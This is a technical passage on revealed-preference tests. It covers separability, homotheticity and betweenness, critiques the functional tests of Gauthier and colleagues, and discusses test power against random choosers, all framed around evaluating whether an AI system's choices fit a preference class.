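False rejections occur because step 4 allows *any* function that matches the data. The evaluator could instead search all the matching functions for the one with the lowest score. This search would amount to an exact test, so it would never reject a member of the class, but it is very hard for some classes.

One such class is *weakly separable* preferences, where goods fall into groups and the ranking of bundles within one group does not depend on the quantities in the others. For instance, an agent's ranking of meals might not depend on which films it watches. Economists assume this whenever they study spending on food by itself. Echenique (2014) proved in *Testing for separability is hard* that deciding whether a dataset fits separable preferences is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every large dataset. *The Empirical Content of Revealed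 Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) uses only necessary conditions for weak separability, so some data can pass without being separable.

The functional version uses the *Slutsky terms* of a demand function. The term Sᵢⱼ measures how demand for good i responds to the price of good j when the agent also gets just enough extra income to afford its old bundle:

Sᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ ∂xᵢ/∂I.

Goldman and Uzawa proved in 1964 that preferences are weakly separable exactly when, for every good i in one group and j in the other,

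Sᵢⱼ = κ (∂xᵢ/∂I)(∂xⱼ/∂I),

where κ can vary from budget to budget but is the same for every such pair of goods. If films become dearer and the agent is compensated, its meals can change only because it now spends a different total on meals. Foods must then respond in the same ratio as they would to extra income. If extra income raises demand for fish twice as fast as demand for rice, the compensated change must also affect fish twice as much as rice.

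Checking this equation takes only derivatives of the fitted function and some multiplication. Demand for at least one good in each group has to respond to income, or the equation can hold trivially. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that a polynomial-time test is possible if a small, controlled test size is allowed.

This is consistent with Echenique's result because the functional test solves an easier problem. An exact test has to be right about every dataset, including those where a tiny change in one purchase would reverse the result. A functional test can be wrong with probability δ, doesn't have to detect systems within the margin, and assumes that demand is smooth. The number of questions it needs still rises steeply with the number of goods.

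### The income-derivative test for homothetic preferences

If a homothetic agent has a single best bundle at every budget, its purchases at fixed prices are proportional to its income, so x(p, I) = I a(p), where a(p) is what it buys with an income of 1. The second derivative ∂²x/∂I² is therefore zero. Gauthier and colleagues use the average size of this derivative as the score.

Suppose a household buys 5 units of food with an income of 10, 8.6 with 20 and 11.7 with 30, all at the same prices. A homothetic household would have bought 5, 10 and 15. The first rise in income adds 3.6 units and the second adds 3.1, so the second derivative of demand with respect to income is about −0.005. The functional test can reject homotheticity from these purchases, but HARP cannot because only income changed.

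A zero second derivative of demand with respect to income does not guarantee that preferences are homothetic. The paper's proof of this implication extends the straight line down to an income of zero, where the agent can afford nothing, and concludes that the line passes through the origin. But the paper also assumes that all incomes lie between two positive numbers, and over that range demand can be a straight line that would miss the origin if extended.

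The previous section's agent with constant absolute risk aversion is a counterexample. With α = 0.01 and prices of 1 and 2 in the two states, it buys the following:

| Income | Bought in state 1 | Bought in state 2 | Share spent on state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 146 | 77 | 49% |
| 600 | 246 | 177 | 41% |
| 900 | 346 | 277 | 38% |

Each extra 300 of income adds 100 units in both states, so the second derivative is zero. The same is true at any other prices, as long as the agent buys some of both. The agent's score is therefore zero even though its spending shares change a great deal, and no amount of data will lead the test to reject it. Regularity fails because no positive λ(ε) exists for any margin smaller than this agent's distance from the class.

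A test of the second derivative does not distinguish constant absolute from constant relative risk aversion, because both families pass it. HARP can distinguish them once relative prices vary.

Sampling incomes down to zero would repair the proof but not the test, which assumes that demand functions have no kinks. At these prices, the agent buys only the first state when its income is below about 69, so its demand function has a kink at that income.

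A better restriction is I ∂x/∂I = x. The derivative of x/I with respect to income is (I ∂x/∂I − x)/I², so this equation holds everywhere if and only if purchases are proportional to income. For the agent in the table, the two sides differ by about 46 units in the first state and 23 in the second, at every income shown.

Either restriction identifies homothetic preferences only if the system maximises some utility function. For example, a system that buys I pᵢ/(p₁² + p₂²) of each good i scores zero on both restrictions, because its purchases are proportional to income. But it would also make the two purchases in the earlier example, which together violate GARP. The evaluator therefore has to fit a demand function that comes from utility maximisation, or test for GARP as well.

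### A small ripple can have a large second derivative

The argument for continuity also has a gap. Learning guarantees that the fitted function gives nearly the right bundles on average. Theorem 4.1 requires this to imply that the scores are close, but for the restrictions above, the scores depend on derivatives. The paper's appendix proves that two scores are close if the demand functions and their derivatives (including second derivatives for the homothetic restriction) are close at every budget. This condition is much stronger than closeness on average, and the learning result does not guarantee it.

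A fitted demand function can be close to the true one while its second derivative is far off. Suppose both prices are 1 and the system spends half its income I on each good, so its demand is homothetic. Suppose the fitted demand is I/2 + 0.001 sin(100 I) for the first good, with the opposite ripple for the second. Each fitted quantity is always within 0.001 of the true one, but its second derivative reaches 10, when the true value is 0. If we make the ripple a hundred times smaller and a hundred times faster, the second derivative reaches 1,000.

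The Lipschitz assumption does not exclude such ripples, because the ripple changes the slope by at most 0.1 in both cases. Matching the purchases does not exclude them either, because a ripple can always fit between a finite number of observed budgets and be zero at each of them.

If the evaluator happens to fit a rippled function, the test rejects a homothetic system. The paper's stated assumptions therefore do not guarantee the bound of δ on false rejections.

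A ripple in the fit can cause a false rejection, but it cannot make the test miss a system that a regular restriction would detect. If the system is at least ε from the class and the fitted function is within η of the system, the fitted function is at least ε − η from the class. Regularity then gives the fitted function a score of at least λ(ε − η), even without continuity.

### Which smoothness bound closes the gap

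Even with a limit on the size of the second derivative, a fitted function can get ever closer to the true one without its score improving. Suppose the two differ by a ripple of height h and frequency ω, which has a second derivative of up to hω². We can make h as small as we like and raise ω to hold this maximum at 10.

A limit on the *third* derivative does work. The ripple's third derivative reaches hω³, and

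hω² = h^(1/3) (hω³)^(2/3).

If hω³ is at most M, the second derivative is at most h^(1/3) M^(2/3), which goes to zero as h does. The Landau–Kolmogorov inequalities give bounds of the same form for smooth functions in general. The bound M must hold for both the true demand function and the fitted one. The budgets must also cover the whole range, with no region sampled only rarely, because the average gap could be small even if the gap in that region were large.

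With this repair, cutting the error in the second derivative to a tenth requires a fit a thousand times closer, because of the cube root. The restriction I ∂x/∂I = x is less demanding because it uses only a first derivative. For a ripple, hω is the square root of h × hω², so a limit on the second derivative is enough, and cutting the error in the first derivative to a tenth requires a fit only a hundred times closer. The Slutsky terms also use only first derivatives, so a limit on second derivatives with respect to prices and income would be enough for separability.

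Regularity is a separate problem, because the proof of Theorem 4.1 assumes it and none of the appendix's proofs for particular restrictions derives a λ(ε). The agent with constant absolute risk aversion shows that no λ(ε) exists for the second-derivative test. The paper's restriction for betweenness preferences is only a necessary condition, so a system outside that class may score zero too. If a restriction vanishes only on the class, extra smoothness can help here as well, because it can make the set of possible demand functions compact, and a continuous score that is positive everywhere on a compact set has a positive minimum. But this proves only that a suitable λ(ε) exists, and the evaluator needs its value for step 2.

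The paper's introduction avoids the issue by using the score as the measure of distance from the class. A system outside the margin then has a high score by definition, so regularity holds automatically. However, the margin no longer directly describes what the system buys. By this measure, the agent in the table is at distance zero from the homothetic class.

### What the evaluator has to know beforehand

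An exact test needs only the prices, incomes and purchases. Algorithm 1 also needs L, γ and λ, and the repair above needs a bound on higher derivatives as well.

Data can show that a proposed L is too small. If two budgets 0.1 apart lead to bundles 1 apart, L is at least 10. But no finite dataset can show that L is large enough, since demand might jump somewhere between the observed budgets. No value of L is large enough for a language model that answers in whole numbers, because its purchases have to jump as prices change continuously. The evaluator could ask for decimal quantities or percentages of income, though the model may still round its answers.

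The assumption about the sampling distribution is easier to meet for an evaluator who writes the questions than for an economist who has only a record of past purchases. The guarantee applies only to that distribution, so a system that departs from the class only at budgets the evaluator rarely draws counts as close to the class, however large the departure.

Gauthier and colleagues describe their results as "primarily existence results". They note that L and the sampling distribution may be hard to determine in practice, and leave estimating or bounding such quantities from data to future work.

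An earlier version of their paper shows how hard it is to run the test without a formula for demand. To find γ for its simulations, it generated pairs of demand functions from the almost ideal demand system, a standard parametric family, and took the largest distance between the two functions in any low-scoring pair. The resulting threshold is valid only if the system's demand resembles that family, so a test that uses it is no longer model-free.

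## How can betweenness preferences be tested?

A preference over lotteries satisfies *betweenness* if every probability mixture of two lotteries ranks between them. If an agent prefers lottery A to lottery B, it must rank a coin flip between them below A and above B. Every agent that maximises expected utility satisfies betweenness, and so do some other agents, including some that are averse to disappointment. An agent that violates betweenness may pay for a coin flip between two lotteries it values equally, or pay to avoid one.

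### Lotteries as points in a triangle

Suppose every lottery pays $4,000, $3,000 or nothing. We can draw each lottery as a point, with the chance of winning at least $3,000 on the horizontal axis and the chance of winning $4,000 on the vertical axis. The points fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), where the lottery always pays nothing; (1, 0), where it always pays $3,000; and (1, 1), where it always pays $4,000. A mixture of two lotteries lies on the straight line between them.

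An indifference curve joins lotteries that the agent ranks equally. These curves slope downwards, because a higher chance on either axis is better.

*Independence* requires that if an agent is indifferent between lotteries A and B, it stays indifferent when both are mixed with any third lottery in the same proportion. The agent's indifference curves are then straight and parallel. A continuous preference satisfies independence exactly when the agent maximises expected utility.

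Betweenness requires the indifference curves to be straight but lets their slopes differ. Eddie Dekel and Soo Hong Chew proposed it in the 1980s as a weaker substitute for independence, and economists still build on it. *Mixture-betweenness* (Payró, 2025) uses it to model choice under uncertainty and the wish to commit in advance.

*The Two Faces of Independence* (Burghart, Epper and Fehr, 2014) considers *homotheticity* for lotteries alongside the other two axioms. It requires that the ranking of two lotteries stay the same when we mix both with the worst outcome in the same proportion. Such a mixture multiplies both of a lottery's coordinates by the same factor, so this is the same property as homotheticity for bundles, with two probabilities in place of two goods. The indifference curves can bend, but each must be a scaled copy of the others.

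### A utility that depends on the lottery's own value

Under expected utility, the value of a lottery is the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Dekel and Chew showed that a betweenness preference has a similar formula, in which the utility of a prize can also depend on the value V of the whole lottery:

V = p₁ u(x₁, V) + p₂ u(x₂, V) + …

Here pᵢ is the probability of prize xᵢ. Since V appears on both sides, we have to solve an equation to find it.

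Suppose an agent values $4,000 at 1, $3,000 at 0.7, and winning nothing at −V, where V is the value of the lottery it played. Winning nothing is then worse for the agent when the lottery was better. For an 80% chance of $4,000, V = 0.8 − 0.2V, so V ≈ 0.67.

If we fix V, the equation is linear in the probabilities, so the lotteries with that value lie on a straight line. The slope can change with V. For this agent, the lines get steeper as lotteries improve, from a slope of about 2.3 near the worst outcome to about 5.7 near the best (ignoring the minus sign).

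### Independence is betweenness plus homotheticity

Burghart and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies independence if and only if it satisfies both betweenness and homotheticity. They assume that the preference is complete, transitive and continuous, and that moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one always improves a lottery.

If independence holds, using the worst outcome as the third lottery gives homotheticity. Using B as the third lottery gives betweenness, because mixing B with itself gives B, so independence compares a mixture of A and B with B.

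For the other direction, betweenness makes the indifference curves straight, so it remains to show that any two are parallel. Both curves meet the triangle's edge between the worst and best outcomes, because every lottery is exactly as good as some gamble between those two outcomes. We can therefore shrink the higher curve towards the worst outcome until it meets the lower one on that edge. By homotheticity, the agent is still indifferent between all points on the shrunken curve. One of those points is also on the lower curve, so the two curves lie on the same line. Shrinking doesn't change a line's slope, so the original curves were parallel. An agent with straight, parallel indifference curves maximises expected utility.

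### Which answers refute which axiom

The common-ratio problem, a version of Maurice Allais's paradox, distinguishes betweenness from independence. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) asked people to choose between A, an 80% chance of $4,000, and B, a certain $3,000. Most chose B, but in a second question most preferred A′, a 20% chance of $4,000, to B′, a 25% chance of $3,000.

Each option in the second pair is the matching option in the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, so choosing B over A but A′ over B′ violates homotheticity, and therefore independence, but not betweenness. The disappointment-averse agent above makes the same choices, since it values B at 0.70 and A at 0.67, but A′ at 0.11 and B′ at 0.10.

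To test betweenness, we can add an equal mixture to each question. M is an equal mixture of A and B, and M′ is an equal mixture of A′ and B′. If we read every choice as a strict preference, the possible answers include these:

| First choice | Second choice | Homotheticity | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B′ | not refuted | not refuted |
| B | A′ | refuted | not refuted |
| M | M′ | not refuted | refuted |
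| M | A′ | refuted | refuted |

Independence fails whenever either of the other axioms fails.

An agent with stable preferences can choose both M and M′. Suppose it values a lottery at 0.9 times the square root of the chance of at least $3,000, plus 0.1 times the square root of the chance of $4,000. This is an example of *rank-dependent utility*, a theory in which agents distort probabilities. The agent values M at 0.917, B at 0.900 and A at 0.894, so it strictly prefers the mixture. Dividing every winning chance by four halves all three values, so the ranking stays the same.

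### Asking about mixtures directly

Camerer and Ho (1994) tested betweenness with questions that each compared two lotteries on the same line. Participants could report a strict preference or indifference.

There are eight possible sets of strict answers to the three pairwise questions about A, M and B. Two rank M between A and B, as betweenness requires, four rank M first or last, which violates betweenness, and two are cycles. A system that answers at random therefore passes a quarter of the time.

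A system that picks M over both A and B does not necessarily violate betweenness, because it may be indifferent among all three. Its indifference curve would then have to lie exactly along the line the evaluator drew. This is unlikely, but an exact test cannot rule it out if choices are interpreted as weak preferences.

The evaluator can rule out indifference by making the mixture M slightly worse. M gives a 40% chance of $4,000, a 50% chance of $3,000 and a 10% chance of nothing. If the system still picks the mixture over both A and B when these chances change to 39%, 50% and 11%, it must strictly prefer M to both.

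Another method is to use lotteries from two lines that cross, as in this made-up example:

| Lottery | $4,000 | $3,000 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Q | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| R | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| S | 10% | 75% | 15% |

Suppose a system chooses P over R, P over S, Q over R and Q over S. An equal mixture of P and Q is the same lottery as an equal mixture of R and S, with chances of 30%, 40% and 30%. Under betweenness, a mixture of P and Q is at least as good as the worse of the two, and a mixture of R and S is at most as good as the better of the two. The four choices would therefore make this lottery better than itself, so they violate betweenness.

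Indifference cannot explain these answers. The agent would have to be indifferent along both lines. Since the lines cross, it would then be indifferent between some lotteries and others that give a higher chance of $4,000 and the same chance of nothing.

The same idea extends to larger datasets. Under betweenness, if a system ranks several lotteries above L and several others below it, no mixture of the first group can equal a mixture of the second. An evaluator with a full ranking can check this for every lottery using linear programming, a fast standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. Any failure refutes betweenness. If the ranking passes, some straight line separates the better lotteries from the worse ones for each lottery, but betweenness also requires that these lines not cross inside the triangle.

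### The Zurich experiment

Burghart and colleagues tested betweenness indirectly, by testing homotheticity and independence. A preference that satisfies homotheticity but not independence must violate betweenness.

In each question, participants in a Zurich laboratory chose one of nine lotteries spaced evenly along a line in the triangle. Half the questions had prizes of 40, 20 and 0 Swiss francs, and the other half had 60, 40 and 20. Each of these payoff ranges had 14 lines that sloped downwards, so that a higher chance of the top prize came with a higher chance of the bottom one. Two further questions in each range checked that participants preferred better chances. At the end, the computer picked one question at random, and the participant played the lottery they had chosen in it for real money.

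A downward-sloping line works like a budget with positive prices, where the "goods" are the two probabilities on the axes. HARP therefore applies directly.

The independence test is simpler because an expected-utility maximiser's indifference curves all have the same slope. On a line steeper than these curves, the agent chooses the end with the highest chance of the top prize. On a flatter line it chooses the other end, and on a line with the same slope it may choose any point. The test therefore checks whether a single slope can explain all 14 choices.

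The analysis covers 110 of the 162 participants. It excludes 18 who always chose the same end of the line in at least one payoff range, 15 who failed a question about better chances, and 19 whose choices were too far from satisfying GARP. Always choosing the same end passes every test, so excluding the first group lowers the share of participants who appear to maximise expected utility.

Only nine participants satisfied HARP perfectly in both ranges, so Burghart and colleagues used the Houtman–Maks index. They set cut-offs by comparing participants with 15,000 simulated random choosers. Under these cut-offs, participants counted as consistent with homotheticity if at least 10 of their 14 choices passed in each range, and with independence if at least 11 did.

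By these standards, 74 participants were consistent with homotheticity and 37 with independence. The summary figure in the 2014 working paper gives 76 for homotheticity, but the counts in its table add up to 74. Burghart later published a journal version as sole author, *The two faces of independence* (2020).

Everyone who met the independence cut-off also met the homotheticity cut-off. Another 37 people, about a third of those analysed, met only the homotheticity cut-off. Burghart and colleagues conclude that these 37 violate betweenness but not homotheticity, a combination that has received little attention. The usual versions of prospect theory, the best-known psychological theory of risky choice, violate both axioms.

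### Why the indirect inference is weak

The perfect scores give this conclusion almost no support. Nine participants passed the independence test perfectly in both ranges, and nine passed HARP perfectly in both. They must be the same nine people, because every expected-utility preference is homothetic. So no participant passed HARP perfectly in both ranges while failing independence. When the ranges are considered separately, only one participant passed HARP perfectly but failed independence in the lower range, and only one in the higher.

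There is also a logical gap. The theorem is about preferences, while the tests are about finite sets of choices, and choices that pass HARP need not come from a homothetic preference. Suppose a participant takes the middle lottery on two of the experiment's lines:

| Slope of the line | Chance of 40 francs | Chance of 20 francs | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 50% |

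No single slope explains both choices, so they violate independence. They satisfy HARP, with a product of about 1.006, so some homothetic preference fits them. Some betweenness preference also fits them, because the two lines don't cross and an indifference curve could lie along each. Choices that fail independence and pass HARP can therefore still satisfy betweenness.

The experiment includes lines that cross, and if someone chooses from the middle of each of two crossing lines, indifference can no longer explain the choices. Checking those choices directly would give better evidence about betweenness than comparing two scores.

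A further problem with comparing participants with random choosers is that a high score shows only that someone did better than uniform chance, not that they belong to the class. For example, if a participant only just meets the homotheticity cut-off in a range, no homothetic preference can explain more than 10 of the 14 choices.

An agent outside the class can also get a perfect score. Suppose the disappointment-averse agent above takes part in the lower range and values the middle prize at 0.7, as before. On the 11 lines with slopes up to 3.5, it chooses the end with the highest chance of 20 francs, and on the three lines with slopes of 5 or more it chooses the other end. An agent that maximises expected utility and values the middle prize at 0.8 would make the same 14 choices, so the disappointment-averse agent passes the independence test perfectly. The test misses its violation of independence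 in the common-ratio problem because the lines in that problem have a slope of 4, and the experiment has no line with a slope between 3.5 and 5.

The two cut-offs also differ in strictness. The simulated choosers for homotheticity picked from all nine lotteries, and about 0.03% of them reached the homotheticity cut-off. Those for independence picked only from the two ends of each line, and about 7% of them reached the independence cut-off. The number of people who meet only the homotheticity cut-off depends partly on these settings.

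### Betweenness in purchases

Betweenness also restricts purchases of claims that each pay out in one state of the world. Let state s have probability πₛ and price pₛ, and let xₛ be the payout that the agent buys in that state. If it buys some of everything, the last unit of money must be equally useful in every state. With u′ for the extra utility from a slightly larger payout, this means that

u′(x₁, V) = kₛ u′(xₛ, V), where kₛ = (πₛ/π₁)(p₁/pₛ).

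Under expected utility, u′ doesn't depend on V, so x₁ and kₛ determine xₛ. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2014) used this to characterise expected utility. Under betweenness, the evaluator would also need to know V, which is unobservable. But x₁, x₂ and k₂ contain information about V, because they must satisfy the same equation for state 2. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that with more than two states, x₁, x₂, k₂ and kₛ determine the demand xₛ in any further state.

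This gives a condition on derivatives. We make a table of the rates at which the five quantities x₁, x₂, k₂, kₛ and xₛ change with each price and with income, using one row per quantity. Eliminating V from the equations for states 2 and s leaves one equation that links the five rows, so the table's *rank*, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most four.

The paper's own rank condition, which omits k₂ and requires the other four rows to have rank at most three, can reject agents that satisfy betweenness. Suppose there are four states, and prices change so that the agent buys more in state 4 but the same amounts in states 1 and 2, with k₃ unchanged. The lottery's value V rises, and u′ can change with it. The agent may then buy a different amount in state 3 even though x₁, x₂ and k₃ are the same, and only k₂ would reflect the change in V.

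With k₂ included, the condition is correct, but it can refute betweenness only when there are at least five states. Multiplying all prices and income by the same number leaves the budget set unchanged, so with S states the evaluator can vary only income and S − 1 relative prices independently. The rank therefore cannot exceed S, and with three or four states every demand function that is unaffected by such rescaling satisfies the condition.

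An evaluator who writes the questions can avoid this problem by also varying the probabilities. The probabilities affect the link between the five quantities only through k₂ and kₛ, so the same link must hold when they change. If we add columns for the probabilities, the condition can refute betweenness with as few as three states.

Gauthier and colleagues stress that the condition is necessary but not sufficient, so it can refute betweenness but never establish it. Demand in a further state may depend only on the four quantities even if no function u(x, V) produces that dependence. Like other functional tests, this one also requires smooth demand.

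### Exact tests exist for expected utility

Freer and Martinelli set out the exact test of expected utility for choices between lotteries as a linear programme. The unknowns are the utilities of the prizes, and each choice gives one inequality, that the chosen lottery has at least as much expected utility as the rejected one. Some expected-utility preference rationalises the data if and only if all the inequalities have a common solution.

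In the common-ratio problem, let $0 have utility 0, $4,000 have utility 1 and $3,000 have utility m. Under expected utility, strictly preferring B (a certain $3,000) to A (an 80% chance of $4,000) requires m > 0.8. Strictly preferring A′ (a 20% chance of $4,000) to B′ (a 25% chance of $3,000) requires 0.2 > 0.25m, or m < 0.8. No value of m satisfies both.

Purchases are harder to test because the payouts can take any value. Suppose there are two equally likely states. A system buys (10, 4) at prices (1, 2), and (9, 5) at prices (1, 3). These purchases satisfy GARP. If the system is risk-averse and maximises expected utility, then u′ falls as the payout grows, and in each question it is proportional to the price:

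- In the first question, u′(10) = λ₁ and u′(4) = 2λ₁.
- In the second question, u′(9) = λ₂ and u′(5) = 3λ₂.

Since 10 is more than 9, λ₁ is at most λ₂. Since 5 is more than 4, 3λ₂ is at most 2λ₁. No positive λ₁ and λ₂ satisfy both inequalities, so a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser could not have made these purchases. Taking logarithms turns each comparison into a limit on the difference between two unknowns, so the shortest-path algorithm for HARP can test larger datasets of this kind.

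This calculation requires known probabilities. Echenique and Saito (2015) provide an exact test for agents whose probabilities are subjective and unknown to the evaluator. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2020) give a general method that covers several classes of preference under risk and uncertainty.

The argument above fails under betweenness because the two purchases may have different values of V. The function u′ can then differ between the questions, so we can't conclude anything by comparing u′(10) in one with u′(9) in the other. An exact test would have to search over functions of two variables, with V unknown in every question and defined by the function being sought.

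None of these works gives an exact finite-data test for the whole betweenness class. Freer and Martinelli's examples cover homotheticity, independence and two weaker forms of independence, but not betweenness.

An evaluator can still settle some cases. Every expected-utility preference satisfies betweenness, so if the data pass an exact test of expected utility, some betweenness preference fits them. If the data fail the check on mixtures, no betweenness preference fits. If they fail the expected-utility test but pass the check on mixtures, the evaluator can't tell from these tests whether a betweenness preference fits.

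## How often does a test accept a system outside the class?

A system with no preferences, such as one that answers every pairwise question by tossing a fair coin, is the easiest to detect. With three options, the coin-tossing system still passes the cycle test with probability 3/4.

Asking more questions lowers this probability by an amount that depends on how the evaluator arranges them. With ten separate triples of options (30 questions), the coin-flipper passes only if its choices form no cycle in any of the ten, which has probability (3/4)¹⁰, or about 5.6%.

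Asking about every pair in one set of options works much better. With n options there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the coin-flipper is equally likely to give any of 2^(n(n−1)/2) sets of answers. Exactly n! of these contain no cycle, one for each ranking of the options, so the coin-flipper passes with probability n!/2^(n(n−1)/2).

| Options | Questions | Coin-flipper passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% |
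| 4 | 6 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 2.2% |
| 8 | 28 | 0.015% |

Testing every pair of eight options takes 28 questions, two fewer than testing ten separate triples, but a system that chooses by coin flip is several hundred times less likely to pass. Those 28 pairs form 56 overlapping triples, and the test rejects the system if any of them contains a cycle.

### Why a coin-flipper is an easy opponent

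A system that chooses at random is inconsistent everywhere, so almost any set of questions will show that it is outside the class. It is much harder to detect a system that is outside the class because of a few specific inconsistencies.

Suppose a system ranks twenty options consistently, except that three adjacent options form a cycle. The evaluator presents 60 of the 190 possible pairs, chosen at random. The test rejects the system only if all three pairs in the cycle are among the 60, which happens about 3% of the time. A system that chose by coin flip would pass the same test less than once in a million attempts.

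A system can also be coherent and still be outside the class. At incomes below about 69, the earlier agent with constant absolute risk aversion spends all its income on the cheaper state. A risk-neutral agent, whose preferences are homothetic, does the same, so the first agent's choices at those incomes pass a test of homotheticity.

Suppose the evaluator offers twenty budgets with incomes below 69, ten at prices (1, 2) and ten at prices (2, 1). HARP rejects random spending on these budgets more than 99% of the time but never rejects the agent with constant absolute risk aversion. High power against random choice therefore doesn't show that a test can detect the departure the evaluator cares about.

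### Random spending

Random choice is nevertheless the standard alternative against which to measure the power of tests on budget data. Gary Becker proposed in 1962 that economists consider consumers who choose at random among the bundles that use up their income. In 1987, Stephen Bronars turned this into a measure of power by simulating such consumers and counting how many violate GARP.

In the earlier two-purchase example, the system has an income of 10 at prices (1, 2) and then (2, 1). The first purchase contributes to a violation only if it includes more than 10/3 units of the second good, because only then would it have cost less than 10 in the second question. A third of the first budget line meets this condition, and a third of the second line meets the matching condition for the first good. A violation requires both, so a random consumer violates GARP with probability 1/3 × 1/3, or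 about 11%.

Bronars also proposed two variants of this consumer. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) applied all three to two laboratory experiments. In one, participants divided money between themselves and a partner at varying rates of exchange. In the other, they chose gambles, trading a larger prize against a better chance of winning it. The table gives the share of choosers who violated GARP.

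| Chooser | Giving | Gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on every budget | 75% | 91% |
| Random, but closer to equal spending on each good | 59% | 80% |
| Random, centred on participants' average spending | 44% | 86% |
| Actual participants | 9% | 44% |

The power of the giving experiment is 75% or 44%, depending on which random consumer the evaluator assumes. Allowing for inefficiency also reduces power. If a chooser fails only when its CCEI is below 0.95, the uniform consumer fails 59% of the time in the giving experiment and 80% in the gambling experiment.

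Reinhard Selten's 1991 index of predictive success combines power with the observed pass rate. Selten measured how restrictive a theory is by its *area*, the share of all possible outcomes that the theory allows. In 2011, Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford applied this to GARP, where the area is the probability that a uniformly random consumer passes. The index is the actual pass rate minus the area. Heufer and Hjertstrand used this index to compare GARP with HARP on the Spanish households.

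In the giving experiment, 91% of participants and 25% of uniform consumers passed, so the index, which is the difference between the two rates, is 0.66. In the gambling experiment, the rates were 56% and 9%, so the index is 0.47. An index near zero can mean either that the test accepts everybody, including uniform consumers, or that it rejects everybody. Because the index uses only uniform consumers for comparison, it doesn't measure how far from the class a system could be and still pass.

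### Resampling real choices

Andreoni and colleagues object that the uniform consumer ignores where people choose on their budget lines. If the lines cross far from anyone's purchases, the uniform consumer would often violate GARP, but real people rarely would, even if they did not maximise any utility function.

In 2002, Andreoni and Miller introduced an alternative that builds artificial participants from real choices. For each budget, the evaluator randomly draws one of the purchases that real participants made on it. The test's power is the share of artificial participants who violate GARP.

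Suppose two people face the budgets in the two-purchase example:

| Person | Buys at prices (1, 2) | Buys at prices (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | (2, 4) | (2, 6) |
| Ben | (6, 2) | (4, 2) |

Ann and Ben both satisfy GARP. But an artificial participant who gets Ann's first purchase and Ben's second has bought (2, 4) and then (4, 2), which violates GARP. Only this one of the four equally likely combinations does so, so the power is 25%, compared with 11% for the uniform consumer. If Ann had bought (8, 1) and then (1, 8), and Ben (6, 2) and then (2, 6), no combination would violate GARP and the power would be zero.

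Resampling has the opposite fault when people's tastes differ. If some participants always favour one good and the rest always favour the other, a mixture of their choices looks far more erratic than any real person's. Andreoni and colleagues propose a weighted version, which draws the purchase for one budget mainly from people who chose similarly on the other budgets. If the evaluator sets a very strict standard of similarity, the artificial participants are nearly copies of the real ones, and the measured power is close to the violation rate already observed. A very loose standard reduces the method to simple resampling. Andreoni and colleagues give no optimal standard and suggest reporting the power over a range of them.

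Both versions need a panel of participants who faced the same budgets. An evaluator with a single AI system would have to assemble one from other systems or from the same system in different roles. The artificial participants also make only choices that someone in the panel made, so a new system with an unusual way of choosing may behave like none of them.

The same paper offers three *power indices* that do not require specifying an alternative model of behavior. They measure how much the data or the budgets would have to change before a violation appeared. They can help an experimenter compare designs, but they are not probabilities of detecting a system outside the class.

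### A guarantee against every smooth departure

Gauthier and colleagues instead ask for power against *every* system outside the margin ε. They keep the Lipschitz assumption and the distance measure from their functional tests.

The argument uses the same learning result. After enough random questions, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every Lipschitz demand function that fits the purchases is within ε of the system's true one. In that case, if the system is more than ε from every member of the class, no member fits the purchases and an exact test rejects the system.

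Three theorems express this result in forms that suit different evaluators:

- Theorem 3.1 takes the margin ε and the error probability δ as given, and gives the number of questions.
- Theorem 3.2 takes the number of questions and the margin, and gives the error probability.
- Theorem 3.3 takes the number of questions and the error probability, and gives the smallest margin at which detection is guaranteed (plus an arbitrarily small extra amount).

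As with the functional tests, the guarantee holds only for the sampling distribution. If the evaluator draws only from the twenty small budgets above, the agent with constant absolute risk aversion is at distance zero from the homothetic class, so the guarantee does not cover it.

### Does learnability supply what the proof needs?

The theorems rest on the *learnability* of Lipschitz demand functions, but the proof requires more than the definition of learnability provides. The definition requires only that *some* algorithm return a function close to the truth, and the paper defines n(ε, δ) as the smallest number of questions for which such an algorithm exists. The proof requires *every* function that fits the data to be close to the truth, since the member of the class that fits might not be the one the algorithm returns. An algorithm could pick a function from the middle of those that fit,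 and so be close to the truth while others are still far away.

The underlying theory does provide the stronger property, though it may take more questions. The paper's bound on the sample size comes from work by Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra (2006) and uses a measure of how freely the functions in a class can vary. When this measure is finite at every scale, as it is for Lipschitz functions on a bounded range of budgets, a standard result in learning theory guarantees that, with enough data, the average error on the sample is close to the average error over the whole sampling distribution for all the functions at once. A function that fits perfectly has no error on the sample, so its overall error must be small. The theorems are therefore sound if n(ε, δ) means the number of questions needed to make the overall error small for every function that fits the sample.

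A second gap is that the proof considers only members of the class that are Lipschitz with constant L, while GARP accepts a dataset if *any* increasing utility function rationalises it, including one whose demand jumps. The utility function from Afriat's theorem is piecewise linear, and its demand jumps as prices change. So the stated number of questions applies to a stricter test, which rejects unless some member with Lipschitz constant L fits the purchases. The proof does not establish that GARP or HARP alone has the same power at that sample size.

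### How many questions the guarantee takes

With ℓ goods, the paper's bound on the number of questions is

O( (1/ε²) · [ ln²(1/ε) · (L/ε)^(ℓ+1) + ln(1/δ) ] ).

The O means "at most a constant times this". Reducing the error probability δ raises the bound only slightly, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. The margin ε has a much larger effect. With two goods, the main term grows as 1/ε⁵, so halving the margin multiplies the bound by about 32, ignoring logarithmic factors. With four goods, the factor is 128. If multiplying all prices and income by the same number leaves purchases unchanged, the exponent falls by one and these factors halve.

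The constant is unspecified, so the formula gives how fast the number of questions grows, but not the number itself. We can get a number for a simple case by counting directly. Suppose income is always 1, L is 1, and the evaluator draws the prices of two goods uniformly between 1 and 2. (An L of 1 is large enough for any agent that spends fixed shares of its income.) The possible price pairs form a square, which we divide into 29 × 29 = 841 small squares.

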